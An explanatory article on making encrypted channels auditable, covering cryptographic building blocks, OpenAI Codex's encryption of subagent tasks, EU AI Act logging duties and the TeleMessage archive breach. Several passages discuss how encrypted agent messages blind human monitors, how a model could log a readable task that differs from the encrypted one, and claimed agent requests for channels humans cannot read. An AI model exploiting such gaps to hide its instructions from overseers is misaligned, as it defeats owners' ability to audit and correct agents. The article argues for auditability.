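# Encrypted channels that can still be audited

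## What do encryption and an audit trail each protect?

Encryption makes a message readable only to someone with the right key. An audit trail is a record that lets someone who was not present establish later who sent what and whether the record is intact. The two are hard to combine for the same correspondence because a record is easiest to check when the checker can read it, and encryption is meant to stop outsiders from reading. Cryptographers have developed several techniques that ease this conflict. They apply to letters between people, dealings between companies, and the work of AI agents, which are AI systems that act and send messages for someone, using tools or other agents.

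Suppose a water company wants to buy 500 pumps. Its agent negotiates with a pump manufacturer's agent through a relay, a server that neither firm controls. The seller's agent opens at $910 a pump, the buyer's agent offers $790, and they settle on $840. The two firms are the agents' owners. The operators, who run the machines and software on which the agents work, may be other companies. An auditor is anyone entitled to check afterwards what an agent sent or did, whether an owner, an outside examiner, a regulator or a court. A year after the deal, an auditor wants to know what price the agents agreed on, whether the seller's agent really made the offer that the buyer's firm has on file, and whether there are other messages that nobody has handed over.

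### Hashes, keys and signatures

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short value of fixed length, 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. The same input always gives the same hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash, or to work back from a hash to an input that is hard to guess. But a hash doesn't hide a price that is easy to guess. If the buyer's agent publishes the hash of "840", a competitor can hash every whole number up to 10,000 and find the price in well under a second.

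Symmetric encryption uses one secret key to encrypt and decrypt, so the two agents must first share it. Public-key encryption gives each party a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to that party, and a private key, which only that party can use to decrypt them. In practice, public-key methods mostly serve to set up a symmetric key, and the classic method is Diffie-Hellman key agreement. Both agents know a large prime p and a number g. The buyer's agent picks a secret x and sends g^x mod p (the remainder after division by p), and the seller's agent picks a secret y and sends g^y mod p. Each agent then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, modulo p, and both get g^(xy) mod p. The relay operator sees both transmitted numbers but has no practical way to compute the shared value from them on an ordinary computer if p is large enough.

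Encryption alone does not stop someone from altering a message. A stream cipher combines each bit of the message with a bit of a random-looking keystream, so changing one bit of the ciphertext (the encrypted text) changes the same bit of the message. An attacker who can guess the message can therefore turn it into any other message of the same length without knowing the key, as Borisov, Goldberg and Brewer (2004) explain in *Off-the-Record Communication, or, Why Not To Use PGP*. Someone at the relay who guesses that a message reads "$840" could deliver "$940" instead. The usual remedy is a message authentication code (MAC), a short value that the sender computes from the message and a secret key shared with the recipient. The recipient repeats the computation and checks that the two values match. Encryption with this check built in is called authenticated encryption.

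A message authentication code (MAC) proves who wrote a message only to its recipient. If the seller's agent receives a message with a valid MAC that it did not produce itself, the buyer's agent must have produced it, because only those two agents hold the key. An outsider cannot draw that conclusion, because the seller's agent could have invented the message and computed the MAC itself. The signer creates a digital signature with a private key that nobody else holds, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The signature therefore proves authorship to a third party without the signer's cooperation.

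### Where the ends of a channel are

Transport Layer Security (TLS) protects most web traffic. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) is the current standard. It specifies a channel between two endpoints that allows only authenticated encryption. The server always proves its identity, and the client can do so too. Only the endpoints can read the data, and an attacker on the network cannot change it undetected. The channel does not hide the data's length, but the endpoints can add padding to obscure it.

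All of this holds for one connection. If the buyer's agent connects to the relay by TLS, and the relay has a separate TLS connection to the seller's agent, then the relay is an endpoint both times and every message sits on it in readable form between the two legs. Such relays are ordinary. A draft proposal, IETF's *E2EE HTTP* (2026), lists reverse proxies, load balancers, content delivery networks and API gateways among the places where TLS ends and plaintext appears. (The IETF is the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards.)

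In end-to-end encryption only the communicating endpoints hold the keys, so the relay's staff cannot read the messages it carries. *SoK* (Scheffler and Mayer, 2023), a survey of content moderation under encryption, defines it as authenticated encryption over a channel that lacks the cryptographic material to read a message or to alter it without detection. By this definition, a single TLS connection is end-to-end with respect to a network company that only carries the traffic. Whether TLS is end-to-end therefore depends on who counts as an end. In the pump sale the ends should be the two agents, but with TLS to the relay, each agent's encrypted connection ends at the relay.

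*Definition of End-to-end Encryption* (Knodel et al., 2023), an IETF draft that has since expired, is stricter. It says confidentiality fails if anyone can decrypt the content at any intermediate point, and a third party cannot justify access under the user's identity by claiming to have the user's consent. An auditor with a decryption key would be hard to fit into that definition. The draft also lists account identities, timestamps and message sizes as information that remains exposed when content is encrypted. So the auditor could still learn from the relay's records that the two agents exchanged, say, nine messages on a Tuesday afternoon.

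### Why a private channel leaves poor evidence

Borisov and colleagues begin with Alice and Bob, who write to each other using PGP, an email encryption program that combines long-lived encryption keys with digital signatures. Eve, an eavesdropper, cannot read their messages but stores them all. Some time later she gets Bob's private key through a burglary or a subpoena. She can then read the whole correspondence, and Alice's signatures prove that Alice wrote her part of it. This is disastrous for private conversation, but the auditor of the pump sale needs roughly the same ability to read past messages and prove who wrote them.

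Off-the-record messaging, the protocol they proposed instead, removes both of Eve's advantages. The Signal protocol, which Scheffler and Mayer describe as its successor, has brought the same two protections to messaging apps.

Forward secrecy means that messages already sent stay confidential even if somebody later obtains the parties' current keys. In the off-the-record protocol, each message carries a fresh Diffie-Hellman value. The parties use these values to derive new encryption keys as they go, and they delete the old secrets once no message in transit needs them. After that, nobody can rebuild an old key, not even the parties themselves. If the relay has kept every ciphertext from the pump negotiation, those ciphertexts will stay unreadable even if both firms hand over every key they still have. Forward secrecy does not prevent an agent from saving the plaintext, but the auditor cannot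 decrypt the stored traffic to check the saved copy against it.

Deniability, as Scheffler and Mayer define it, means that no coalition of parties, even one that includes the recipient, can prove that a sender sent a specific message. The off-the-record protocol achieves this by authenticating messages with MACs under a shared key instead of signing them. The parties sign only their Diffie-Hellman values, so Alice's signature shows that she chose her value but not what she wrote afterwards. If the buyer's firm shows the auditor a transcript in which the agents settled on $790, and the seller's firm shows one with $840, both transcripts can carry valid MACs. The protocol also deliberately uses a malleable stream cipher, to make it obvious that outsiders could also have tampered with a transcript.

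Deniability concerns only cryptographic proof, so the auditor may well believe the seller because the bank transfer was for 500 times $840. But Scheffler and Mayer attribute forward secrecy and deniability to both TLS 1.3 and Signal. A firm that builds its agents' channel from standard parts should therefore expect the channel itself to supply little evidence, and will have to add something that does.

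### Commitments

One such addition is a commitment, a short value that fixes a message without revealing it. The sender computes the value from the message and a random number, then hands it over. To open the commitment later, the sender reveals the message and the random number, and anyone can repeat the computation and compare the results. *Commitment Schemes and Zero-Knowledge Protocols* (Damgård and Nielsen, 2008) compares this to putting a note in a padlocked box, giving the box away and keeping the key. The scheme is hiding if the recipient cannot learn the message from the value, and binding if the sender cannot change the message after committing.

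The simplest form uses a hash function: C = H(r, m), where m is the message and r is a fresh random number, for example one of 256 bits. When the agents settle on $840, the buyer's agent draws r, computes C = H(r, 840) and deposits C with the relay, which stores it with the date. A curious employee at the relay can no longer find the price by guessing, because each guess would have to be tried with 2^256 possible values of r. A year later, the buyer's firm gives the auditor r and 840. The auditor hashes them, gets C, and knows that the figure was fixed no later than the day of the deposit. To claim $790 instead, the firm would have needed some r′ with H(r′, 790) = C, which means finding two inputs with the same hash.

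Without the random number r, a binding commitment cannot hide anything, because a reader can compute the commitment to every candidate value and see which one matches. The random number also needs a fixed length. Otherwise, the string 12840 could be read as r = 12 with a price of 840, or as r = 128 with a price of 40.

The opened commitment shows what the buyer's side had written down, but not whether the seller agreed to it. To show that, both agents would have to sign C. If the buyer's firm refuses to open the commitment or loses r, C is useless.

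In *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, Pedersen (1992) describes the commitment C = g^m h^r. The numbers g and h belong to a group of prime order q, which in his construction is a set of q numbers multiplied modulo a larger prime p. The message m and the random number r range from 0 to q − 1, and nobody may know the exponent that turns g into h. A trusted party can choose g and h, or the participants can choose them through a coin-flipping protocol. The factor h^r hides m. According to lecture slides from TU Graz, g^m alone hides only unpredictable messages, and a price is too easy to guess.

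For example, let p = 23, q = 11, g = 2 and h = 3, and commit to m = 4 with r = 7. Then C = 2^4 × 3^7 mod 23 = 9. Somebody who sees the 9 learns nothing about m, however much computing power they have, because every m from 0 to 10 has exactly one r that produces 9. For m = 6, it is r = 4. A sender who finds that second pair can cheat by opening the 9 as a 6. But two different openings of one commitment always reveal the forbidden exponent, which equals (m − m′)/(r′ − r) modulo q. Here it is (4 − 6)/(4 − 7), or 8 modulo 11, and 2^8 mod 23 = 3 confirms it. So cheating is at least as hard as finding the exponent. Finding it is the discrete logarithm problem, which anyone can solve by hand in a group of 11 elements. Nobody has published a practical method for solving it on ordinary computers in the very large groups that real systems use.

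The arithmetic also lets the buyer's agent do something the plain hash form does not, which is to show that a commitment given to its owner and another given to the auditor contain the same price without revealing that price. The agent reveals only the difference between the two random numbers, r − r′, and dividing one commitment by the other must then give h^(r − r′). Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data, often build on commitments.

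A Pedersen commitment hides the message even from someone with unlimited computing power, but it binds the sender to that message only while discrete logarithms remain hard to compute. A commitment made with suitable public-key encryption binds the sender permanently, because the ciphertext determines the message, but it keeps the message secret only until someone breaks the encryption.

No two-party commitment scheme can be both unconditionally hiding and unconditionally binding. Damgård and Nielsen give a short argument for this. Suppose the buyer's agent has sent a commitment C to the price 840. If C is unconditionally hiding, there must be some value r′ that would open it as 790. If there were none, a reader with unlimited time could try every r′, rule out 790, and so learn something about the price. But if such an r′ exists, a sender with unlimited time can also find it and open C as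 790. The argument holds for any protocol in which each of the two parties sees everything the other sends, but it does not cover noisy channels or schemes spread over many parties.

A designer therefore has to choose which guarantee will depend on a computation being infeasible. For audit records, the choice depends partly on how long each guarantee must last. A false opening does harm only if someone can compute it before the audit ends, but a thief can keep a stolen commitment for decades until someone finds a way to read it. That favours unconditional hiding for prices that must stay secret long after the audit, provided that auditors stop accepting openings of Pedersen commitments if discrete logarithms ever become easy to compute.

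### Four demands on a record

To call a channel "auditable" can mean any of four things, and a technique that delivers one of them may do nothing for the others:

- The entry is genuine: the party named as its author produced it.
- The entry is unaltered since then.
- Nothing is missing. This is completeness, a property of the whole record and not of any entry in it.
- Access to the record is itself recorded, so that the firms can find out who has read it.

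A plain signature shows only that an entry is genuine and unaltered. Borisov and colleagues observe that the theft of a signing key does not invalidate a signature the recipient has already checked. An auditor, however, first sees the signature long afterwards, and a thief with the key can sign a new message and put last year's date on it. The auditor therefore needs separate evidence of the date, such as a copy deposited at the time.

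Signatures don't show whether a record is complete. If the seller's agent had also sent a signed message offering $800 a pump in return for the buyer paying a fee to a certain consultant, and both firms had since deleted it, every remaining message would still verify. Signed serial numbers would expose a gap between message 7 and message 9, but not the loss of the last message or a second conversation on another channel. Logs built on Merkle trees, in which one short hash identifies the exact list of entries, make it possible to detect that an entry was removed, but not that a message was never entered.

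A signature does not record who has read the message. Readers can check signatures and decrypt messages privately, and using a copied file or key leaves no trace. To get a record of access, the firms have to make readers go through a person or machine that keeps one, such as a key holder who logs every request. The firms then depend on the key holder to log honestly and on no reader already having a copy.

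## Why are agents' messages being encrypted, and who can no longer read them?

In the pump sale, each firm could at least read what its own agent sent. Since June 2026, many users of Codex, OpenAI's tool for writing software, have been unable to do that. For a large job, Codex's main agent can write tasks for several subagents, which work in parallel. One might revise an interface while another writes tests. Codex used to store these tasks as plain text on the developer's computer, but now it often stores them as ciphertext that only OpenAI can decrypt.

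### The change in Codex

On 5 June 2026, OpenAI merged a change titled "Encrypt multi-agent v2 message payloads" into Codex's public source code on GitHub. The change reached users three days later in version 0.138.0, according to *The Encrypted Delegation Problem* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a personal blog about Codex. The change affects Multi-Agent V2, the newer of Codex's two systems for coordinating agents. The older system still passes tasks in plain text.

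The models behind the main agent and its subagent run on OpenAI's servers, while Codex runs on the developer's computer and carries messages between them. *Codex Is Still Open Source* (2026), a blog article, describes how a task now reaches the subagent. The main agent's model writes an instruction, such as to review the authentication changes and report regressions. OpenAI's Responses API, the interface through which programs use its models, encrypts the instruction before it leaves OpenAI's servers. Codex stores the ciphertext and sends it back unchanged when it starts the subagent. The API then decrypts it and gives the subagent the plain text.

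So the developer's own machine has taken the place of the untrusted relay. OpenAI's service holds the key and can read every task, so this isn't end-to-end encryption. The encryption prevents the developer, who usually owns the agents or works for their owner, from reading the tasks.

Developers can still see which commands a subagent ran, which files it changed and what result it returned. But if it deleted a file it should have kept, the log no longer shows whether the main agent ordered the deletion or the subagent misunderstood a sensible task. A person or monitoring program on the developer's machine also can no longer read the task and stop a bad one before the subagent acts.

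OpenAI already sent the model's reasoning and the compressed state of long conversations to Codex as ciphertext. *Codex Is Still Open Source* distinguishes these from the tasks because reasoning stays within one model, while a task sets another agent to work. That distinction seems right for an audit, since a company can hold its staff to account without knowing their thoughts but would struggle to do so without a record of the work they were assigned.

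### Which models encrypt, and what developers asked for

Ignat Remizov, chief technology officer of the payment service Zolvat, objected on 13 June in a bug report, *Regression* (ignatremizov, 2026). He asked OpenAI to keep a readable copy of each task beside the ciphertext. The report was still open on 27 July, with no official answer (Vaughan, 2026).

The models that force encryption changed over the summer. Codex has a setting that should turn the new system off, but for a while it had no effect on GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* (2026). OpenAI then apparently made GPT-5.5's messages readable again. Of the GPT-5.6 models, the larger Sol and Terra forced encryption, while the smallest, Luna, did not. Vaughan traces the problem to the model catalogue that ships with Codex, which assigns each model a version of the multi-agent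 system and overrides the user's setting. Developers could edit the catalogue or switch to Luna, but either workaround lasts only as long as OpenAI supports the old system. Some developers also reported that subagents never received their task because the API could not decrypt it, even when both agents used the same model.

By late autumn, OpenAI had documented encryption as part of the design of a related product, a feature for running several agents through its API that was still in beta. As of 22 November 2026, the guide to this feature covered the whole GPT-5.6 family, including Luna, as well as the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer who uses the feature sees who sent each message and to whom, the short name of the task, and an unreadable string in place of the text. The subagents' ordinary output remains readable, since the guide's sample code prints it. But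 in this mode the API doesn't offer summaries of the models' reasoning, which might have hinted at what the main agent wanted. The guide is for developers building their own products, so it doesn't settle what Codex itself does with each model, but it does make it hard to regard the June change as a temporary defect.

### What OpenAI has not explained

OpenAI gave no reason in the code change or the API guide. The closest thing to an explanation is a remark to the magazine InfoWorld, quoted by Vaughan, that the protocol "remains under development". Outsiders' guesses are mostly of two kinds.

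One possible explanation is that OpenAI wants to prevent distillation, the training of a rival model on a stronger model's output. A capable agent's instructions to its subagents are useful training material because they show how to break a hard problem into parts. The Decoder points out that people had recently suspected Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, of distilling its GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

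The other guess is data privacy. OpenAI's API already encrypts intermediate results so that a customer's program can keep them and send them back with the next request. This way, OpenAI doesn't have to store the plain text on its servers. The Decoder considers this explanation just as plausible, and simpler.

Privacy could explain why the text is encrypted in transit, but not why the developer can't have a readable copy. Before June, the tasks were stored in plain text on the developer's own machine, next to the code they referred to. Hiding them there doesn't protect anyone's data from OpenAI, which decrypts them anyway. Preventing distillation is a more likely explanation, since it is a reason to hide text from customers, although someone trying to copy the model can still collect the subagents' commands and results. Or OpenAI's engineers may have reused the mechanism they had built for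 reasoning because it was available, without thinking much about audits.

### Encryption between the agents themselves

*Secure Low-Latency Interactive Messaging (SLIM)* (Muscariello, Papalini and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol that can hide the content of agents' messages from a different party, the nodes that route them. These nodes forward messages by name, in the form organisation/namespace/service/id. Agents can encrypt the content end to end with Messaging Layer Security (MLS), an IETF standard for group messaging, so that the nodes see only routing metadata and ciphertext. The version described here, dated 2 November 2026, is an individual draft that four Cisco engineers submitted to the IETF. Anyone may submit such a draft, and the IETF has not endorsed this one.

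MLS is optional in SLIM. Without it, every routing node can read the content, just as a relay can when messages are protected only by TLS to the relay. A firm using SLIM therefore has to check the session's configuration to know whether its relay can read its agents' messages.

Two parties can agree on a key with a Diffie-Hellman exchange, but a group needs a method that still works when members come and go. MLS, which Barnes and colleagues set out in *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Protocol* (2023), arranges the members as the leaves of a binary tree. Each node can have a key pair. Everyone in the group knows the public keys, but only the members below a node know its private key.

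Suppose the pump negotiation has four participants. The buyer's negotiating agent A and legal agent B sit under one branch, and the seller's negotiating agent C and shipping agent D sit under the other. Agent A renews the group's keys as follows:

1. A draws a fresh random secret. From it A derives a secret for the node above A and B, and from that one a secret for the root of the tree. Each step is a one-way function, so nobody can work backwards.
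2. A encrypts the secret of the node above A and B with B's public key. B decrypts it and derives the root secret.
3. A encrypts the root secret with the public key of the node above C and D. Both of them know the matching private key, so one ciphertext serves both.
4. All four mix the root secret with a secret left over from the previous round and derive new message keys from the result. The period in which these keys apply is an epoch.

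A has sent two ciphertexts to reach three members. In a full tree of 1,024 members, A would need ten, compared with 1,023 if it encrypted to each member separately.

The tree also lets the group remove a member with little work. If the seller no longer needs D, a remaining member deletes D's leaf and the keys D knew, then starts a new epoch with a secret encrypted only to the others. D can keep what it has already read but cannot compute the new keys. A new member receives the current epoch's secrets, encrypted to a public key it published beforehand, and cannot derive those of earlier epochs. In SLIM, one of the participants acts as moderator and decides whom to invite and remove.

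MLS prevents the relay from reading any messages, former members from reading those sent after they leave, and newcomers from reading those sent before they join. Like any other newcomer, an auditor who arrives a year after the pump sale can't read the messages about it. The owners are better off than the Codex user because each agent's software has the plain text and can save it. MLS also requires senders to sign their messages, so a saved message can include evidence of who wrote it, which Signal's designers deliberately avoided providing.

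MLS cannot hide a message from whoever runs the agent's model. If the buyer's agent uses a model on another company's servers, it has to decrypt the seller's offer and send the text there to get an answer, so that company can read the offer even though the relay cannot. A firm could easily use MLS between its agent and the seller's while its provider hides the agent's instructions to its own subagents.

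### Reasons for wanting encryption

There is a good case for encrypting agents' messages, even if OpenAI's motives remain unclear. Agents often communicate through queues, where a message may wait until the recipient is ready. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages* notes that transport encryption such as TLS stops protecting a message once it reaches a queue. It advises developers to encrypt and sign the message itself, so that it stays protected however many intermediaries handle it. Signing matters as much as secrecy here, because an agent that acts on a forged instruction can do real damage.

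The contents are often sensitive too. A purchasing agent's messages may contain the highest price its owner would pay, which a competitor or the seller would want to know. An agent that books a medical appointment has to pass on the patient's name and complaint. The people concerned have usually never heard of the relay and haven't agreed to let its staff read their details.

Some people have feared that agents would want secrecy. In January 2026, people shared screenshots from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that appeared to show agents asking for encrypted channels humans could not read. The screenshots are poor evidence of what agents want. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, looked into three of the most widely shared. He linked two to people marketing messaging apps for AI and could not find the third post on the site. The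 security company Wiz also found that Moltbook could not check whether an account belonged to an agent or to a person running a script. Even a post by an agent might only reflect its owner's prompt. In the Codex case, a company rather than an agent made the messages unreadable.

### The legal duty to keep records

The European Union's AI Act gives some owners and suppliers a legal reason to care who can read agents' messages, because it imposes logging duties for "high-risk" systems. It divides these duties between the provider, who develops a system and markets it under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it professionally.

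- Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use. Only for remote biometric identification does the article list minimum contents, such as the start and end of each use.
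- Article 19 obliges the provider to keep the logs that are under its control, for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
- Article 26(6) puts the same duty on the deployer, again for at least six months and only for logs under its control.

None of these articles mentions messages between agents. Whether a delegated task is a relevant event depends on the system, though it is hard to see how anyone could trace a harmful action to its cause without knowing who ordered it. The phrase about control is also awkward, because a deployer could satisfy the letter of Article 26(6) by keeping a file of ciphertext for six months without being able to read it.

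Vaughan, citing the security company Salt Security, warned on 24 July 2026 that the high-risk rules would take effect on 2 August. But the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, which entered into force on 27 July (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as machinery and medical devices.

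A coding tool would usually not be high-risk anyway. Annex III covers areas such as biometrics, education, employment, credit, policing and critical infrastructure, but not writing software. The tool could become high-risk if a company used it to evaluate its programmers or to assign them work based on their behaviour, since the annex lists those uses. Writing code for a high-risk product does not by itself make the tool high-risk.

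The Act therefore matters more for what developers build with OpenAI's API than for Codex. For example, a bank that builds a multi-agent system to assess loan applicants' creditworthiness, which is an Annex III use, is the provider and has to design the logging. But if it uses OpenAI's multi-agent feature, it receives the agents' instructions to each other only as ciphertext. Article 25 requires such a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The bank could use this requirement to ask for the instructions in readable form. If OpenAI refused, the bank could pass messages between its agents itself and log them, but it would then have to build the coordination that the API otherwise supplies.

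## Can the parties keep a readable copy without weakening the encryption?

Messages have to be readable at both ends of an encrypted channel, so the simplest way to make the channel auditable is to save a copy at one end. This doesn't change the encryption in transit, and the relay still handles only ciphertext. But a poorly protected copy can expose a message even if the channel is secure, so it matters where the copy is stored and who can open it.

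The pump buyer could have its agent's software write each message to a log on its own machine or send it to an archive server, which may be run by another company. It could also route the agent's traffic through a gateway that ends the TLS connection, reads the contents and opens a new connection to the destination. Or the two agents could add an auditor to their encrypted group as a member visible to everyone.

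| Design | Who can read messages, besides the agents | What one break-in exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Local log | The owner and whoever runs the machine | The messages saved on that machine |
| Archive server holding plaintext | The archive's operator and the owner | Messages of every customer on the server |
| TLS gateway | The gateway's operator | All traffic during the break-in, plus anything the gateway has stored |
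| Auditor in the group | The auditor | Whatever the auditor has saved from all its groups, plus new messages until it loses access |

The local log adds the least risk. An intruder who controls the buyer's machine can read new messages anyway, but the log also gives him the old ones, which forward secrecy would otherwise have protected. The log is weak evidence, however, because the buyer's firm can edit it before the auditor arrives.

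### Remizov's companion field

Codex users had a local log of this kind until OpenAI began encrypting the tasks that a main agent gives its subagents. In his bug report, Ignat Remizov proposes a way to restore it, which Vaughan describes in detail. The subagent would still receive its task through the encrypted field, but each message would also have a required field with the task in plain text, which Codex would save in the local history and traces. Codex would reject a message whose readable field was empty, and would cap the combined payload at 8 KiB to limit storage. Remizov also wrote a working version in his own copy of the Codex source, with a setting for encrypted delivery alone, encrypted delivery with an audit copy, or plain text throughout.

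This would help a developer who is trying to find out why a subagent deleted the wrong file. But the readable copy may not be accurate evidence of the encrypted message, because nothing ensures that the two fields match. In Vaughan's description, the main agent's model writes both, so it could put "delete the old test files" in the encrypted field and "tidy up the tests" in the readable one. Codex would check that the readable field was not empty, save it and forward the ciphertext, which it cannot decrypt. This could happen without any dishonesty, since language models often paraphrase when they write something twice, and the paraphrase may leave out an important detail.

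The endpoint can close the gap by encrypting the same text it logs. Its software writes a string to the log and passes that string to the encryption routine, so the logged and encrypted texts can differ only if someone has tampered with the software. This is easy in the pump sale, because the buyer's own software does the encrypting. In Codex, the text is already encrypted when it reaches the developer's machine. The nearest equivalent would be for OpenAI's API to copy the string it is about to encrypt into the readable field, instead of asking the model to write it again. The developer would then have to trust OpenAI's servers, but would no longer have to trust the model to write the same text twice.

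Where the auditor doesn't trust the sender's software, a commitment can tie the two texts together:

1. The sender draws a random number r and computes C = H(r, m) for the message m.
2. It saves m, r and C in the log, and sends C alongside the ciphertext, which contains m and r.
3. The recipient decrypts the message, recomputes the hash and refuses to act if the result differs from C. Otherwise it keeps C.
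4. The auditor later hashes the logged m and r and compares the result with the C that the recipient kept.

The comparison in step 4 fails if the sender logged a different text, and the recipient's check fails if the sender encrypted a different text. But this only works if the recipient does its part honestly. The seller's agent usually has no reason to help the buyer's agent falsify the buyer's log, though it might if the two were hiding a kickback. In Codex, OpenAI runs the models on both sides, so the check would catch a careless model but not a dishonest provider.

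*The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (Vaughan, 2026) calls encrypted delivery and a readable local copy "orthogonal", meaning that neither interferes with the other. That is true if the encryption is meant to keep outsiders from reading the traffic, but not if OpenAI wants to keep the tasks from its customers. *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* (Vaughan, 2026) suggests that keeping the encrypted field would preserve whatever intellectual property protection OpenAI is after, but a rival who wanted to train a model on the tasks could copy them from the readable field. This may be why OpenAI has been slow to accept the idea. The data format is probably not the obstacle, since OpenAI's API reference already lists readable text as a form that a spawned agent's task can take.

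The workarounds available in the meantime are weaker. A developer can have Codex log each task's short name, which stays unencrypted, or instruct the main agent to write a summary to a file before it starts a subagent. The summary has the same gap as the companion field, and Vaughan concedes that the model may not always follow the instruction. He also recommends making Codex ask for approval before each delegation, because he says the approval prompt shows the task before it is encrypted. That seems to conflict with his own account that Codex receives the text already encrypted.

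### TeleMessage

The best-known failure of an audit copy involved messages between people rather than between agents. TeleMessage, an Israeli company, sold modified versions of Signal, WhatsApp, Telegram and WeChat to organisations that must keep records of their staff's messages. On 1 May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that a press photograph showed Mike Waltz, who had been the US national security adviser, using the company's version of Signal. The app, TM SGNL, used Signal's servers and exchanged messages with ordinary Signal users, who could not tell that the other side was archiving the conversation.

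TeleMessage advertised "End-to-End encryption from the mobile phone through to the corporate archive". The journalist Micah Lee checked this claim against the Android source code, which the company had published. Lee (2025) reports in *Despite misleading marketing, Israeli company TeleMessage, used by Trump officials, can access* that the app decrypted each message as Signal would and put a copy in a second database on the phone, marked as waiting for delivery. A background process then sent the waiting copies to TeleMessage's archive server, which forwarded them to the customer's email or file server. For customers who archived to Microsoft 365, a Microsoft service collected the previous day's messages from TeleMessage once a day, so those messages apparently stayed on the archive server until then.

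The phone sent the copies to TeleMessage's archive server over HTTPS, which protects web traffic with TLS. The server was an endpoint of that connection, so it received the copies as plain text, although TeleMessage called the encryption end-to-end.

Lee had read the code but not run it, and he said he might have misunderstood parts. A hacker who contacted him on 3 May confirmed his analysis. *How the knock-off Signal app used by Trump officials got hacked* (Lee, 2025) describes the break-in. The hacker first noticed that TeleMessage's administration page hashed passwords in the user's browser, with the outdated function MD5. Hashing in the browser defeats the purpose, because anyone who has the hash can send it in place of the password. The hacker guessed that the rest of the system was no better and ran a tool that looks for publicly reachable pages. It found an address on the archive server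 that returned a heap dump, a snapshot of the server's memory, of about 150 MB without asking for a password. The hacker said the whole break-in took 15 to 20 minutes.

The snapshots contained readable Signal, Telegram and WhatsApp messages, with phone numbers and group names. Lee published a redacted Signal message that the server had received less than a second after its timestamp. The encryption type in its record was set to "DO_NOTHING". Lee had not yet worked out how some of the WhatsApp content was encrypted, and the snapshots also held a private key. TeleMessage suspended its service on 5 May, after a second hacker downloaded files.

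Two weeks later Distributed Denial of Secrets, a non-profit that archives leaked data, released 410 GB from the server to journalists and researchers. The data consisted of snapshots of one server's memory, about 2,700 of them if each was 150 MB, which is consistent with the "thousands of heap dumps" that Cyber Daily reports. Some of the data was readable messages and some was only metadata, such as who wrote to whom and when. One unprotected address had exposed many organisations at once, and *TeleMessage customers include DC Police, Andreessen Horowitz, JP Morgan, and hundreds more* (Lee, 2025) uses the data to compile a long list of likely customers. According to Hackread's *DDoSecrets Adds 410GB of TeleMessage Breach Data to Index*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies three weeks to apply the vendor's fixes or stop using the product, even though the flaw had scored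 only 1.9 on the standard ten-point severity scale.

The open address and the browser-side hashing were incompetence, and a better company would have avoided both. The readable messages on the server were a more serious problem, because good engineering elsewhere would not have made them safe. Staff could still have read them, a court could have ordered the company to hand them over, and the next intruder to get in would have had every customer's messages. This is a flaw of the central plaintext archive, not of keeping audit copies. The design TeleMessage advertised, with encryption all the way to the customer's own archive, would have avoided it.

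Better encryption would not have helped the ordinary Signal users on the other side, though. They did not know their messages were being archived, and only telling them could have changed that.

### Encrypting each copy to an auditor

In the safer variant the archive never holds anything it can read. The agent's software encrypts every copy to a public key that belongs to the auditor, who keeps the private key offline. With the Diffie-Hellman arithmetic from the pump sale, it works like this:

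1. On a computer that never connects to a network, the auditor draws a secret a and computes the public key g^a mod p. The agents' software must have a reliable way to check that this key is genuine, since an attacker who substituted his own would be able to read every copy.
2. Whenever the buyer's agent sends or receives a message, its software adds the sender, recipient, time and a serial number to the text.
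3. The software draws a fresh secret e, computes (g^a)^e mod p, derives an encryption key from the result and encrypts the record with it. It attaches g^e mod p and deletes both e and the key.
4. The agent signs the package and sends it to the archive.
5. For an audit, somebody carries the packages to the offline computer on a storage device. The auditor computes (g^e)^a mod p, which is the same number, and decrypts the record.

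Developers should use Hybrid Public Key Encryption, a standard scheme the IETF published in 2022, for the encryption in step 3 rather than assemble their own. With a common elliptic curve, it adds only 48 bytes to each copy.

A hacker who copied everything in this archive would get ciphertext and the size and time of each message. A hacker who took over the agent's machine could read new messages but not the copies already sent, because the software no longer has any e. If TeleMessage's archive had worked this way, the intruder who took snapshots of its memory would have found no readable messages in them.

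This method loses forward secrecy. Even if the agents delete their message keys as Signal does, anyone who collects the packages for years and then obtains the auditor's secret can read all of them, as Eve could with Bob's PGP key.

The firms can limit the damage by changing keys. If they must keep records for six months, the auditor can make a new key pair every month and destroy each private key six months after its month ends. At most seven private keys then exist at any time, so a thief who takes them all can read about seven months of messages instead of ten years' worth. Destroying a private key also makes the copies it decrypts unreadable wherever they are, including any stolen earlier, provided that nobody kept a backup of the key. However, if the auditor loses a key early, it can no longer read that month's copies.

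An offline key also rules out live monitoring. Nobody can search the archive or stop a dangerous instruction as it passes, and a request for "everything about the consultant" means decrypting every message from the period. A firm that wants to intervene in time needs a readable copy somewhere online and has to accept the added exposure. The key also doesn't prevent the agent's software from leaving out a message or encrypting a false one to the auditor, so the commitment described above is useful here too.

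### An auditor as a member of the group

If the agents use the group protocol MLS, they can avoid mismatched copies by adding the auditor to the group. Every member's software then receives the auditor's name and public key. From the next epoch on, the auditor receives the same ciphertext as the seller's agent and decrypts it with the same key, so both get the same text. MLS also numbers each sender's messages within an epoch, so the auditor can notice a gap.

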